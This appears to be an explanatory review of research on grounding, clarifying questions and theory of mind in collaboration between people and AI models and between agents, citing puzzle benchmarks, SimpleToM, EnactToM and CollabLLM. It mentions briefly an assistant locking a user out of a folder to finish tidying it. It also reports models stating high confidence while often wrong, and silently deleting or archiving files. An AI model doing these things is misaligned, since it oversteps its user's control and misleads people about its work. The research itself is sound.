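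Grounding can work even when the partners perceive different things. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which one person saw a clear picture and the other saw only a simple computer-vision program's interpretation of it. The first person mentioned a blue cup. The second could see only a blue square, so the first accepted that description and used the square to point out a yellow pepper underneath. When the researchers built this pattern into a program that interprets descriptions, its accuracy rose by more than 18 percentage points.

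### When a question is worth its cost

A small calculation shows when a listener should ask. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and the likelier one has probability p. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, acting on the wrong one is worth −5, and asking costs c but always reveals the right reading. Then:

value of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

value of asking = 1 − c

Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than 6p − 5, which simplifies to

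c < 6(1 − p).

The 6 is the difference in value between success and failure, and 1 − p is the chance of getting it wrong. If p is 0.7 and c is 0.2, asking is worth 0.8 and acting is worth −0.8. If c stays at 0.2, the assistant should act without asking only if p is above about 0.97.

If a mistake is easy to undo and carries a penalty of only 0.5, the rule becomes c < 1.5(1 − p), and the assistant can act once p passes about 0.87. The coding agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* took little account of how much damage a mistake could do, so they behaved almost as if the threshold were the same in both cases.

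The rule assumes that the answer always leads to the right action, but a mistaken user can give a misleading answer. If the answer leads to the right action with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when c < 6(q − p). Someone who wrongly thinks the final version is safe elsewhere will say yes to "Shall I delete these?", so the answer barely improves on the assistant's first guess. If q were 0.72 and p were 0.7, asking would be worth only 0.12, which is less than c = 0.2. Telling the user what is missing before asking would raise q.

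The assistant should also open both folders before it asks, because this takes the user no effort and may show what "old drafts" refers to.

### The first puzzle study

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) tests grounding between people and AI with a puzzle adapted from earlier studies of human pairs. A Helper sees a pattern of four blocks. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, but can't see the pattern. The Helper has to tell the Worker, by text chat, which pieces to place and where. After a practice round, each pair does four puzzles that use the same target pieces in new arrangements, so it helps to agree on names for them.

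Forty people in the UK each worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board after each move, while the other pairs relied on words alone.

Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the board. This matches earlier work on human pairs, but many of the other results don't.

| | Human pairs in earlier studies | People with GPT-4.1 |
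|---|---|---|
| Over repeated puzzles | Fewer errors | No significant change |
| When the Helper can't see the board | More talk and more checking | About as many words, and fewer clarifications and corrections |
| Names for the pieces | Short names that both partners use | Long descriptions from GPT-4.1, and few shared names |

The second row matters most for cooperation. Human pairs who can't see each other's work compensate by talking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 mostly exchanged brief confirmations and carried on, even though they had more need to check.

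In one conversation, a person following GPT-4.1's instructions asked "is that right?" The model said it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece without asking what they had placed. Another person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 sometimes mentioned the ID numbers its software used for the pieces, and some people started using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". People playing the Worker asked clarifying questions at first, but when GPT-4.1 could see their board, they asked fewer as the puzzles went on. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up on grounding because the model didn't build on their efforts.

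The comparison with human pairs is indirect because those pairs come from earlier studies. Many of them spoke aloud, while the participants in this study typed, and people may check less when typing. There were also only ten people in each combination of role and view. The study is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4.1 behaved than of how far it fell short of what a person would have done in the same chat window.

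### How often newer models ask

In September 2026, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley went back to the recordings for *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They selected turns in which a human Helper had given an instruction. They then asked three models to choose what to do next, showing them the board and pieces either as pictures or as a written description. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification when the Helper told it to place a piece.

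| | Wrong placements, from pictures | Asked, from pictures | Asked, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 47% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 42% | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 33% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

The first column counts only the turns on which the model placed a piece. GPT-5.5 chose pieces more accurately than GPT-5 but asked less often, so newer models don't necessarily ask more. With pictures, GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece as on turns where the Worker had chosen correctly. The other two models asked too rarely to show this pattern.

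A model that follows the rule for asking needs a good estimate of p. The researchers could read the probability GPT-4.1 gave to each piece it chose. This averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, a model using p = 0.97 should go ahead without asking, because 6 × 0.03 is only 0.18. With the true figure of 0.53, asking would be worthwhile at a penalty of up to 2.8.

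The researchers also asked the model, in a separate request, to divide its confidence among all 24 pieces. Its average confidence in the chosen piece was then 0.55, close to its accuracy. But its confidence was still a poor guide to which choices were wrong. Given one right and one wrong placement, its confidence was higher for the right one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

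The models' uncertainty rose much more when the instruction was vague than when the board contained lookalike pieces. When the instruction went from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece", their confidence went from being spread over the equivalent of about four equally likely pieces to about sixteen. They also placed fewer pieces. But when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added lookalikes to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. Often the model became confident in one of the lookalikes.

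An office assistant with this weakness could overlook a second folder called Drafts, because the ambiguity would be in the files, not the wording of the request.

### What helps a person catch a mistake

If the model doesn't ask, the person may still notice that something is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges and judged the Worker's latest move as if they were the Helper. Each person saw one of five versions. About 36% of the moves were correct.

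| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with expressions of doubt on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When people had only the original message, they accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The Worker had often repeated the Helper's words, so "I've placed the spiral piece" sounded fine whichever spiral it had chosen. The Helper could compare a precise description with the target pattern, which made it better evidence, in Clark and Brennan's terms, of what the Worker had understood.

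Adding doubt in the right places cut acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, nearly as low as when people could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers, which no real assistant would have, to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

Warnings based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. People accepted those 13 correct moves only 49% of the time, down from 87% with the description alone. When right and wrong moves are weighted by how common they were, people made a good decision about 54% of the time with these warnings and 56% without them. The difference is too small to show that the warnings made decisions worse overall, but they clearly didn't bring the benefit that well-placed doubt did.

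The participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a live task, they could have asked the Worker a question and learned from the answer. They might also have been more careful if choosing a wrong piece had carried a penalty.

### Grounding in ordinary conversations

A puzzle with 24 similar pieces makes confusion likely, so it may exaggerate the problem. Records of everyday use are a useful check. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed real conversations with OpenAI models from two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the grounding acts, which are moves that add to common ground or repair it.

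The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the human assistants. Users clarified things in 6% of their turns with AI. Users' corrections and rewordings are a better sign of trouble, making up about 23% of their turns with AI and about 7% with a human assistant. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections of conversations, which may explain some of the gap.

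Misunderstandings tended to come in clusters. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was an attempt to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous turn had been one too. Early mistakes may cause later ones, but some requests are also harder than others, which could produce the same pattern.

The researchers then collected 1,740 opening requests from WildChat and tested whether seven models would ask a question when one was needed. The models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered directly when no question was needed, but took the initiative about 2% of the time when a question was needed. The newest model tested was o3-mini, from early 2025.

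The test is somewhat too strict. It counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, although a list of common causes could help the user at least as much as a clarifying question. The test is easier to justify when a user submits code with no instruction, because any answer has to be a guess.

An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), used recorded conversations in which people gave emotional support, taught a language or asked for donations. At each of these people's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 did so in 11%. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is fairer than one based on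 the logs, because the person and the model were answering the same messages.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

If the assistant doesn't ask for missing details, the user may still supply them a few at a time, and the assistant could then recover by revising its first guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do this.

Researchers split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, into small pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

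Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction came in pieces over several turns. GPT-4.1 dropped from 97% to 73% on code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Performance fell even though the models could try several times on tasks with a right answer, and a correct attempt ended the conversation. Given all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction. The pieces therefore contained enough information, and the drop came from receiving them over several turns.

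The models could often still do the task. Their results in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to keep that solution when new details contradicted it. Long answers made this worse because they contained more assumptions for the model to confuse with what the user had said. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, were affected as badly as the others.

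Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when given the original instruction whole and 59% when given it in pieces. Repeating everything so far at every turn raised the 59% to 65%, and one full summary at the end raised it to 77%. Users are therefore better off putting everything in one message if they can, though this requires knowing what the assistant needs.

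Real users would probably behave differently from the simulated one. They might object to a wrong answer right away, start again, or leave out something essential, whereas the simulated user always had all the necessary information to give. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may have changed a good deal by December 2026. The experiment does explain well why one early question can help so much. A wrong assumption affects later answers as well as the first, and the user may not be able to correct it.

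### Why training may discourage questions

In preference alignment, raters usually compare single replies. A complete answer looks helpful immediately, but the benefit of asking a question only appears two or three turns later, after the rater has finished.

Shaikh and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. They trained a small Mistral model on these comparisons and tested it at ten points during training. The longer the training went on, the less the model's grounding acts matched where people used them. Earlier training on examples of good replies had not had this effect. UltraFeedback's ratings came from a model, but grounding acts also became rarer in Llama models trained on human ratings.

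Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to fix the incentive. Their method rewards a reply for how the rest of the conversation turns out:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A simulated user, played by another language model with a goal in mind, continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. The program scores the whole conversation and repeats this with other continuations.
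4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.

The score for a conversation is

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets how much length counts, and a language model rates the interactivity. A useful question can now earn a high reward because it leads to a better result. A pointless question adds length and does little to improve the result, although it could still receive a high interactivity rating.

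The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows results with simulated users for one version of the trained model.

| | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained with CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
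| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The gains are steady but modest, and a model that solves 16.5% of the maths problems is still a weak partner. The gains were also measured with simulated users like those in training, so the study with real people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. With CollabLLM, their satisfaction was 17.6% higher and they spent 10.4% less time than with assistants that hadn't had this training. The time saved suggests that the assistant's questions weren't mostly a burden.

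### Questions that nobody needs

Just telling a model to ask more questions doesn't work very well. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use more grounding acts, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns as an emotional supporter, compared with 28% for humans. Its clarifying questions came at the right moments slightly less often than they would have by chance. Wu and colleagues told a Llama model to ask questions, and it asked some even when it already had the information it needed.

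Each needless question wastes the user's time. A user who has to confirm every deletion will probably start typing "yes" without reading, even when the question is important. Questions can also lead people to reveal private information that the task doesn't require. The rule for asking already allows for these problems. If p is 0.99 and the penalty for a mistake is 5, a question is worth only 0.06.

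The assistant can often get most of the benefit without a separate question by showing its understanding in what it was going to say anyway. "I've archived the 11 drafts from before March" shows the user how the assistant interpreted "clear out" and "old", and the user has to respond only if that interpretation is wrong. The precise descriptions in the puzzle study worked this way, cutting acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without adding a turn to the conversation. This is enough when the user can undo the action, but not when the assistant has already deleted the only copy of something.

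Clark and Brennan point out that when switching speakers is hard, as with letters or email, people try to do more in each turn. An agent that works alone overnight is in that position, because a question it asks at two in the morning may not be answered until nine. It should ask any questions it can foresee before the user leaves. If something unexpected comes up, it can archive what is clearly old, carry on with the rest, and leave the one irreversible deletion until the user is back.

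## Acting on what a partner knows

An assistant that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to act on what it has already inferred about the user. If it infers that the user wrongly believes the final version is in another folder, that helps only if it then handles the drafts differently. Language models have often failed to act on such inferences, though later studies complicate the explanation for this failure.

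### From a mental state to the behaviour that follows

An early demonstration came from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories about everyday situations and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models under test answered three separate questions:

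- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Someone who realises that Mary can't see into the can should expect her to pay and find nothing wrong with her doing so. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including a few released after the paper's first version. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

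| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All five models nearly always recognised that the person was unaware. But GPT-4o did no better than chance at predicting what the person would do, and it called natural behaviour unreasonable in about 85% of the stories. Guessing would have produced that error in only about half of them, so GPT-4o was apparently judging people by facts that only the reader had.

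The wording may explain some of the low scores on judgement, since a model could take the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The question about behaviour is harder to misread in this way. Gu and colleagues also found that people were more consistent across the three questions than models were.

One of GPT-4o's answers shows how the error happens. In the scenario, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. Prompted to think step by step about what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning was that anyone who knew or suspected that there was a snake would keep away, but it didn't address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

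### Literal and functional theory of mind

Predicting that Mary will pay does not help her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do or what they believe and want, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. By that definition, the Pringles questions all test literal theory of mind, except perhaps the one about judgement, so SimpleToM mainly found a gap within literal theory of mind.

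Cooperation needs the functional kind because a partner benefits only from what the other party does. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, suggest a measure of how much knowledge of someone's mind is worth:

value = expected result of the best action given the physical facts and the person's state of mind − expected result of the best action given the physical facts alone

Modeling a partner's beliefs has no value if the system would choose the same action without doing so. A household robot can grasp a cup without modeling anyone's beliefs, but it may need to model them to decide whether to hand the cup over.

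Riemer and colleagues demonstrated the gap with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who notices that the opponent always plays rock can earn 1 per round by playing paper. They measured each model's regret:

regret per round = average payoff of the best possible play − average payoff the model achieved

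A player who chooses moves at random earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1. In a separate prompt, the researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated the regret of a player who always made the best reply to those predictions.

| | Correct predictions | Regret when following the predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
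| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of past rounds | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but still chose its own almost at random. Choosing each of the three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it does very poorly against one that never changes.

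The usual explanation is that models are inconsistent with themselves. A person who predicts that an opponent will play rock again will normally play paper, so psychologists can learn a lot about people by asking for predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model's stated predictions are a poor guide to its actions. These Llama and Mixtral models date from 2023, however, and GPT-5 has since beaten the human average at rock-paper-scissors against opponents that adapt, so the crudest form of the problem has probably gone.

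### Picking the same word

In July 2026, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, developed at Google. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. In the task, two copies of a model each play a character and must pick the same word from a list without communicating.

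Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows. In every version, the instructions tell each player what the other knows.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "stitches" | Both professions use them |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | "scalpel" | The surgeon has only one profession to go on, and the tailor can anticipate that |
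| Neither knows the other's profession | "bicycle" | It has nothing to do with either profession |

The middle case takes the most thought. "Fabric" is the obvious word for a tailor, and "stitches" would be a fair compromise if the surgeon knew about the tailor. But the surgeon doesn't, so the tailor has to avoid both words.

Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios with 14 models. They asked the models only for a word in one prompt, to think step by step in another, and to think about what the partner knew in a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word almost every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, it did poorly unless prompted to think about its partner.

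Most of the other models scored only 20–30% when one player didn't know the other's profession. When neither player knew, they scored 10–30% with the prompt about the partner and close to zero with the other prompts. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. When only one player had been told about the other, models most often misstated or ignored what the partner knew. When neither had been told, models tended to choose the word that suited their own character, as if the partner shared that point of view. In both cases, many models attributed their own knowledge or associations to a partner who didn't have them. In many other games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly, which is closer to the gap Riemer and colleagues had in mind.

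Gemini's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios. If it produces "stitches" as the natural link between a tailor and a surgeon, another copy of it probably will too. It also classified the errors in the models' reasoning, and the researchers haven't yet formally checked its labels against human ones. All the other models were small or medium-sized, so the study can't show how frontier models from other companies would do.

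The expected answer is debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. "Bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the rest, but so does "stitches", because it connects "fabric" with "scalpel". Two sensible people might well choose "stitches", and the researchers would count that match as accidental. They haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows how often human pairs would succeed.

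### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) moved from words to longer tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, where two to four agents, all run by language models, have to put objects in the right places or open and close furniture. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages.

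In one task, an agent knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 in the kitchen but isn't allowed into the kitchen. A second agent knows where the frame is but can't enter that room. A third can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. The first agent should have named the cabinet straight away, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, the second guessed cabinet 40 and sent the third there with the frame. By the time the first agent named the cabinet, the third had no messages left and the episode was nearly over.

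A team completes a task if every physical condition holds at the end. The agents then answer questions about each other's knowledge, such as whether another agent thinks the fridge is open. Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times with each of seven models. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model completed any task in all three runs, but the models answered 45% of these questions correctly. The researchers conclude that models can often state what partners know but can't reliably use it.

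That comparison uses a stricter measure for acting than for answering. If a task counts only when the model succeeds in all three runs, the averages on the hard tasks are 0% for acting and about 16% for answering. The next table uses the average single-run success rate for both.

| | Standard: acted correctly | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: acted correctly | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
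| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

The gap is still wide on the hard tasks but disappears on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models acted correctly considerably more often than they answered correctly. If models could generally identify what their partners knew but failed to use it, the gap should appear on the standard tasks too.

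The way the researchers produced the tasks probably explains part of the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80% of the examples for the standard tasks and 90% of those for the hard ones. The researchers also kept a task only if a model failed it when the information was divided among the agents but completed it when everything was shared. Both steps favour tasks that models fail to complete, but neither selects for difficult belief questions. The belief questions on the hard tasks seem to have been easier than those on the standard tasks, since the average score more than doubled.

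The filter helped isolate the cause of failure. A team that can finish the job with shared information can evidently find the cabinet and open the fridge, so its failures when the information is divided must come from that division. Selection can't explain all the failures, because models that supplied none of the failed examples, such as o3 and the two Gemini models, did just as badly on the hard tasks.

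Juneja and colleagues also read 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to problems with who knew what. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact too late, as with the cabinet. In eight, an agent did something useful but never told the partner who needed to know. The diagnosis of these eight is less well supported. In the paper's main example, an agent opens the fridge and tells nobody, but the score for acting depends only on whether the fridge is open. The agent's silence would have made the team get a belief question wrong, but it can't by itself explain why the task failed.

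The results are also less precise than 300 tasks would suggest. The paper gives 150 tasks for each half of the benchmark, but the percentages and margins of error fit 40. The researchers count missing runs as failures for Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2. They report no results for people, who might also struggle to coordinate through a few messages.

### Playing well with a poor model of the opponent

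The Gemini models' results on the standard tasks raise the possibility that a system can act well without knowing much about its partner's mind. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) studied this directly with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The hider and the seeker each choose one of two options, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't. The opponents were programs with explicit beliefs, so the researchers could compare a model's estimates with the truth.

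A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on examples of good moves and tested against a program that models how its opponent learns. Before training, it finished 50 rounds with an average score of −13.5 when it was the seeker and −14.4 when it was the hider. After training, it averaged +2.3 in the first role and −1.2 in the second. Another version, which learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, also improved in both roles.

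That second version still predicted its opponent's moves poorly. Xie and colleagues measured the squared difference between the probability it assigned to the opponent's next move and the true probability. The average error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

A player can win with bad estimates because they only need to know which option is more likely. Suppose the hider will choose left with a probability of 0.6. A seeker who estimates 0.51 and one who estimates 0.99 will both look on the left, which is the best choice. Their squared errors are 0.008 and 0.152. A seeker who estimates 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01 but no reason to prefer either side.

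What the model had learned also transferred unevenly. Against GPT-5.4, the version trained only on moves averaged +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief about its opponent but had trouble inferring one, which is almost the opposite of Llama 2's problem. On 54 decisions from six recorded games, it chose the best option 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent believed, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the opponent's true belief. In a separate set of 24 games, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were worse than always saying 50%.

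In this game, a model needs only a simple rule to turn the seeker's belief into a good move, because a seeker who expects the hider to go left will probably go left. Knowing what a colleague believes about a set of files is a less clear guide to what to do next.

### Failures in working systems

These games and simulations can't show how often a poor grasp of a partner's knowledge causes trouble in real work. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, made a first attempt to build test questions from actual failures. From a public collection of records of systems in which several language-model agents divide a job, such as writing software, they chose cases already labeled as misalignment between agents.

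A case was usable only if one agent had identifiable knowledge or intentions, another agent acted without taking them into account, and the better action was clear from the record. In one usable case, an agent that works with Spotify needs an access token, and the question is what the supervising agent should provide instead of a password.

They set aside 258 cases, mostly because the "partner" was only a tool for running code, and examined the other 242 in full. Of these, 39 (about 16%) met the criteria. That share is at best a rough guide, because some rejected cases may have involved a misunderstanding that wasn't clear from the record, and 28 of the 39 came from a single combination of software and model, MetaGPT with GPT-4o. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every breakdown between agents as a failure of theory of mind. Many have more ordinary causes, such as a badly designed protocol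 or an agent stuck in a loop.

Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small Qwen model on the 39 questions. The training changed the model so little that every version, including the untrained one, passed the same 2 of 28 test questions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether such training works.

### Why the gap appears, and what narrows it

A model may fail to act on a partner's belief because the belief never comes up. SimpleToM supports this explanation. When Gu and colleagues added the awareness question and the model's own earlier answer to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o's judgement score rose less, from 15% to 42%.

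Vaguer prompts helped much less. Telling the models to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and all three models tested still scored below 40% on judgement when asked to think step by step. A model's reasoning can run to several paragraphs about a snake without covering who knows about it.

Whoever writes a reminder must also know which belief matters. A developer could build that knowledge into an office assistant by having it answer a fixed question before it deletes anything, such as "What does the user think will be left?" This resembles the inspection game's instruction to predict the employer's choice first, which raised three models' payoffs.

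Writing down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing a move won't help every model. In the hide-and-seek games, GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points per game from this as hider, with no clear effect as seeker. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider when it had to do the same against a simple opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. The Qwen runs differed in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole loss. Still, a wrong written prediction could easily mislead a model that would otherwise have followed a simple pattern.

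Other failures begin earlier, with a wrong inference about the partner. GPT-5.4's results in hide-and-seek and many of the errors in the word game suggest this. In these cases, reminding the model of its inference would only repeat the mistake.

Training can help with inference, within limits. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate the probability of the opponent's next move, and it became accurate when the prompt described the kind of opponent. Without that description, its error was more than four times as large. Leaving the description out of half the training examples cut that error by about a third, though the model got worse against the simplest of the learning opponents. Rocca and colleagues expect more from training models in games they can win only by taking a partner's perspective, but they haven't tested this.

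An agent that has the right belief still has to work out what to do about it. In EnactToM, the agents' private notes normally list what each agent knows but not whom to tell. When the researchers allowed the notes to include instructions, such as asking a particular partner to open the fridge and pass on the result, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding who needs which fact seems to be a substantial part of the difficulty.

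Fei and Zhao's *Mental World Modeling*, from July 2026, tries to make every step explicit. Their opening example is another false-belief story, in which someone moves a woman's mug while she is looking away. Their method, MENTIS, needs no extra training and has a language model work through a story in stages:

1. It lists the physical facts and, separately, what each person believes, wants and feels.
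2. It works out what the person in question can see and know.
3. It splits each possible action into a physical part, such as moving a newspaper over a folder, and a meaning, such as reassuring someone.
4. It predicts how each action would change both the scene and people's states of mind.
5. It scores the results for how well they fit the person's beliefs and goals, whether they are physically possible, and whether they are socially appropriate. Ordinary code then picks the best one.

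Fei and Zhao's full method worked best for all eight models they tested, and removing the mental information made each one worse, especially on scenes between people. The test suits the method because they built it around the same stages. The model also chooses among six possible actions for a story character, so the results don't show that an agent would treat its own partner any better.

Fei and Zhao replaced the model's output at different stages with correct answers and traced most of the remaining gap between the method and human performance to step 4, predicting how an action changes the situation. An assistant working overnight also needs to make this prediction. If it moves the signed comments to an archive and leaves no note, the user will open the folder in the morning and think the comments are gone.

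## Keeping a shared goal through joint work

An assistant that archives the signed comments without leaving a note may have understood that they mattered. It did its part of the job but didn't treat the job as joint work with the user.

### What acting together adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses a case from the philosopher John Searle to distinguish acting together from merely acting alike. When it starts to rain, people scattered around a park all run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make exactly the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributed the difference to their intentions, since each dancer runs as part of something that "we" are doing.

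Joint work also requires compatible plans, not just a common aim. Two people may both intend to paint a house together while one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. The same would be true if the user and the assistant both wanted the folder ready for Priya's meeting, but the user expected the old drafts to disappear and the assistant planned to sort them by date.

In 1992 Michael Bratman set out conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of such activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support.

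Mutual responsiveness means each party adjusts its actions and plans to the other's. If the user renames half the files, the assistant should continue with the new names and not restore the old ones.

Commitment to the joint activity means that each party intends the two of them to do it, through plans that fit together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that each must intend it to happen partly through the other's intention. Two people aren't travelling to Boston together in his sense if each plans to throw the other into the boot of the car and drive there. An assistant that locked the user out of the folder to finish tidying it would fail the same condition.

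Commitment to mutual support means being ready to help the partner with their part. In Bratman's example, a traveller who knows the other can't manage the luggage has a reason to carry some of it, because the plan was for both of them to arrive. The user's part is to come to the meeting prepared, so the assistant has a reason to leave a link to the archived comments even though nobody asked for one. Hoffman notes that Bratman settled for a weak version of this condition, which requires partners to be willing to help in at least some circumstances.

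Hoffman also doubts that anyone can intend another person's actions. Bratman answers that each party normally keeps their intention only as long as the other does. If both know this, each can be fairly confident that carrying on will keep the other going too, and can therefore intend that "we" act.

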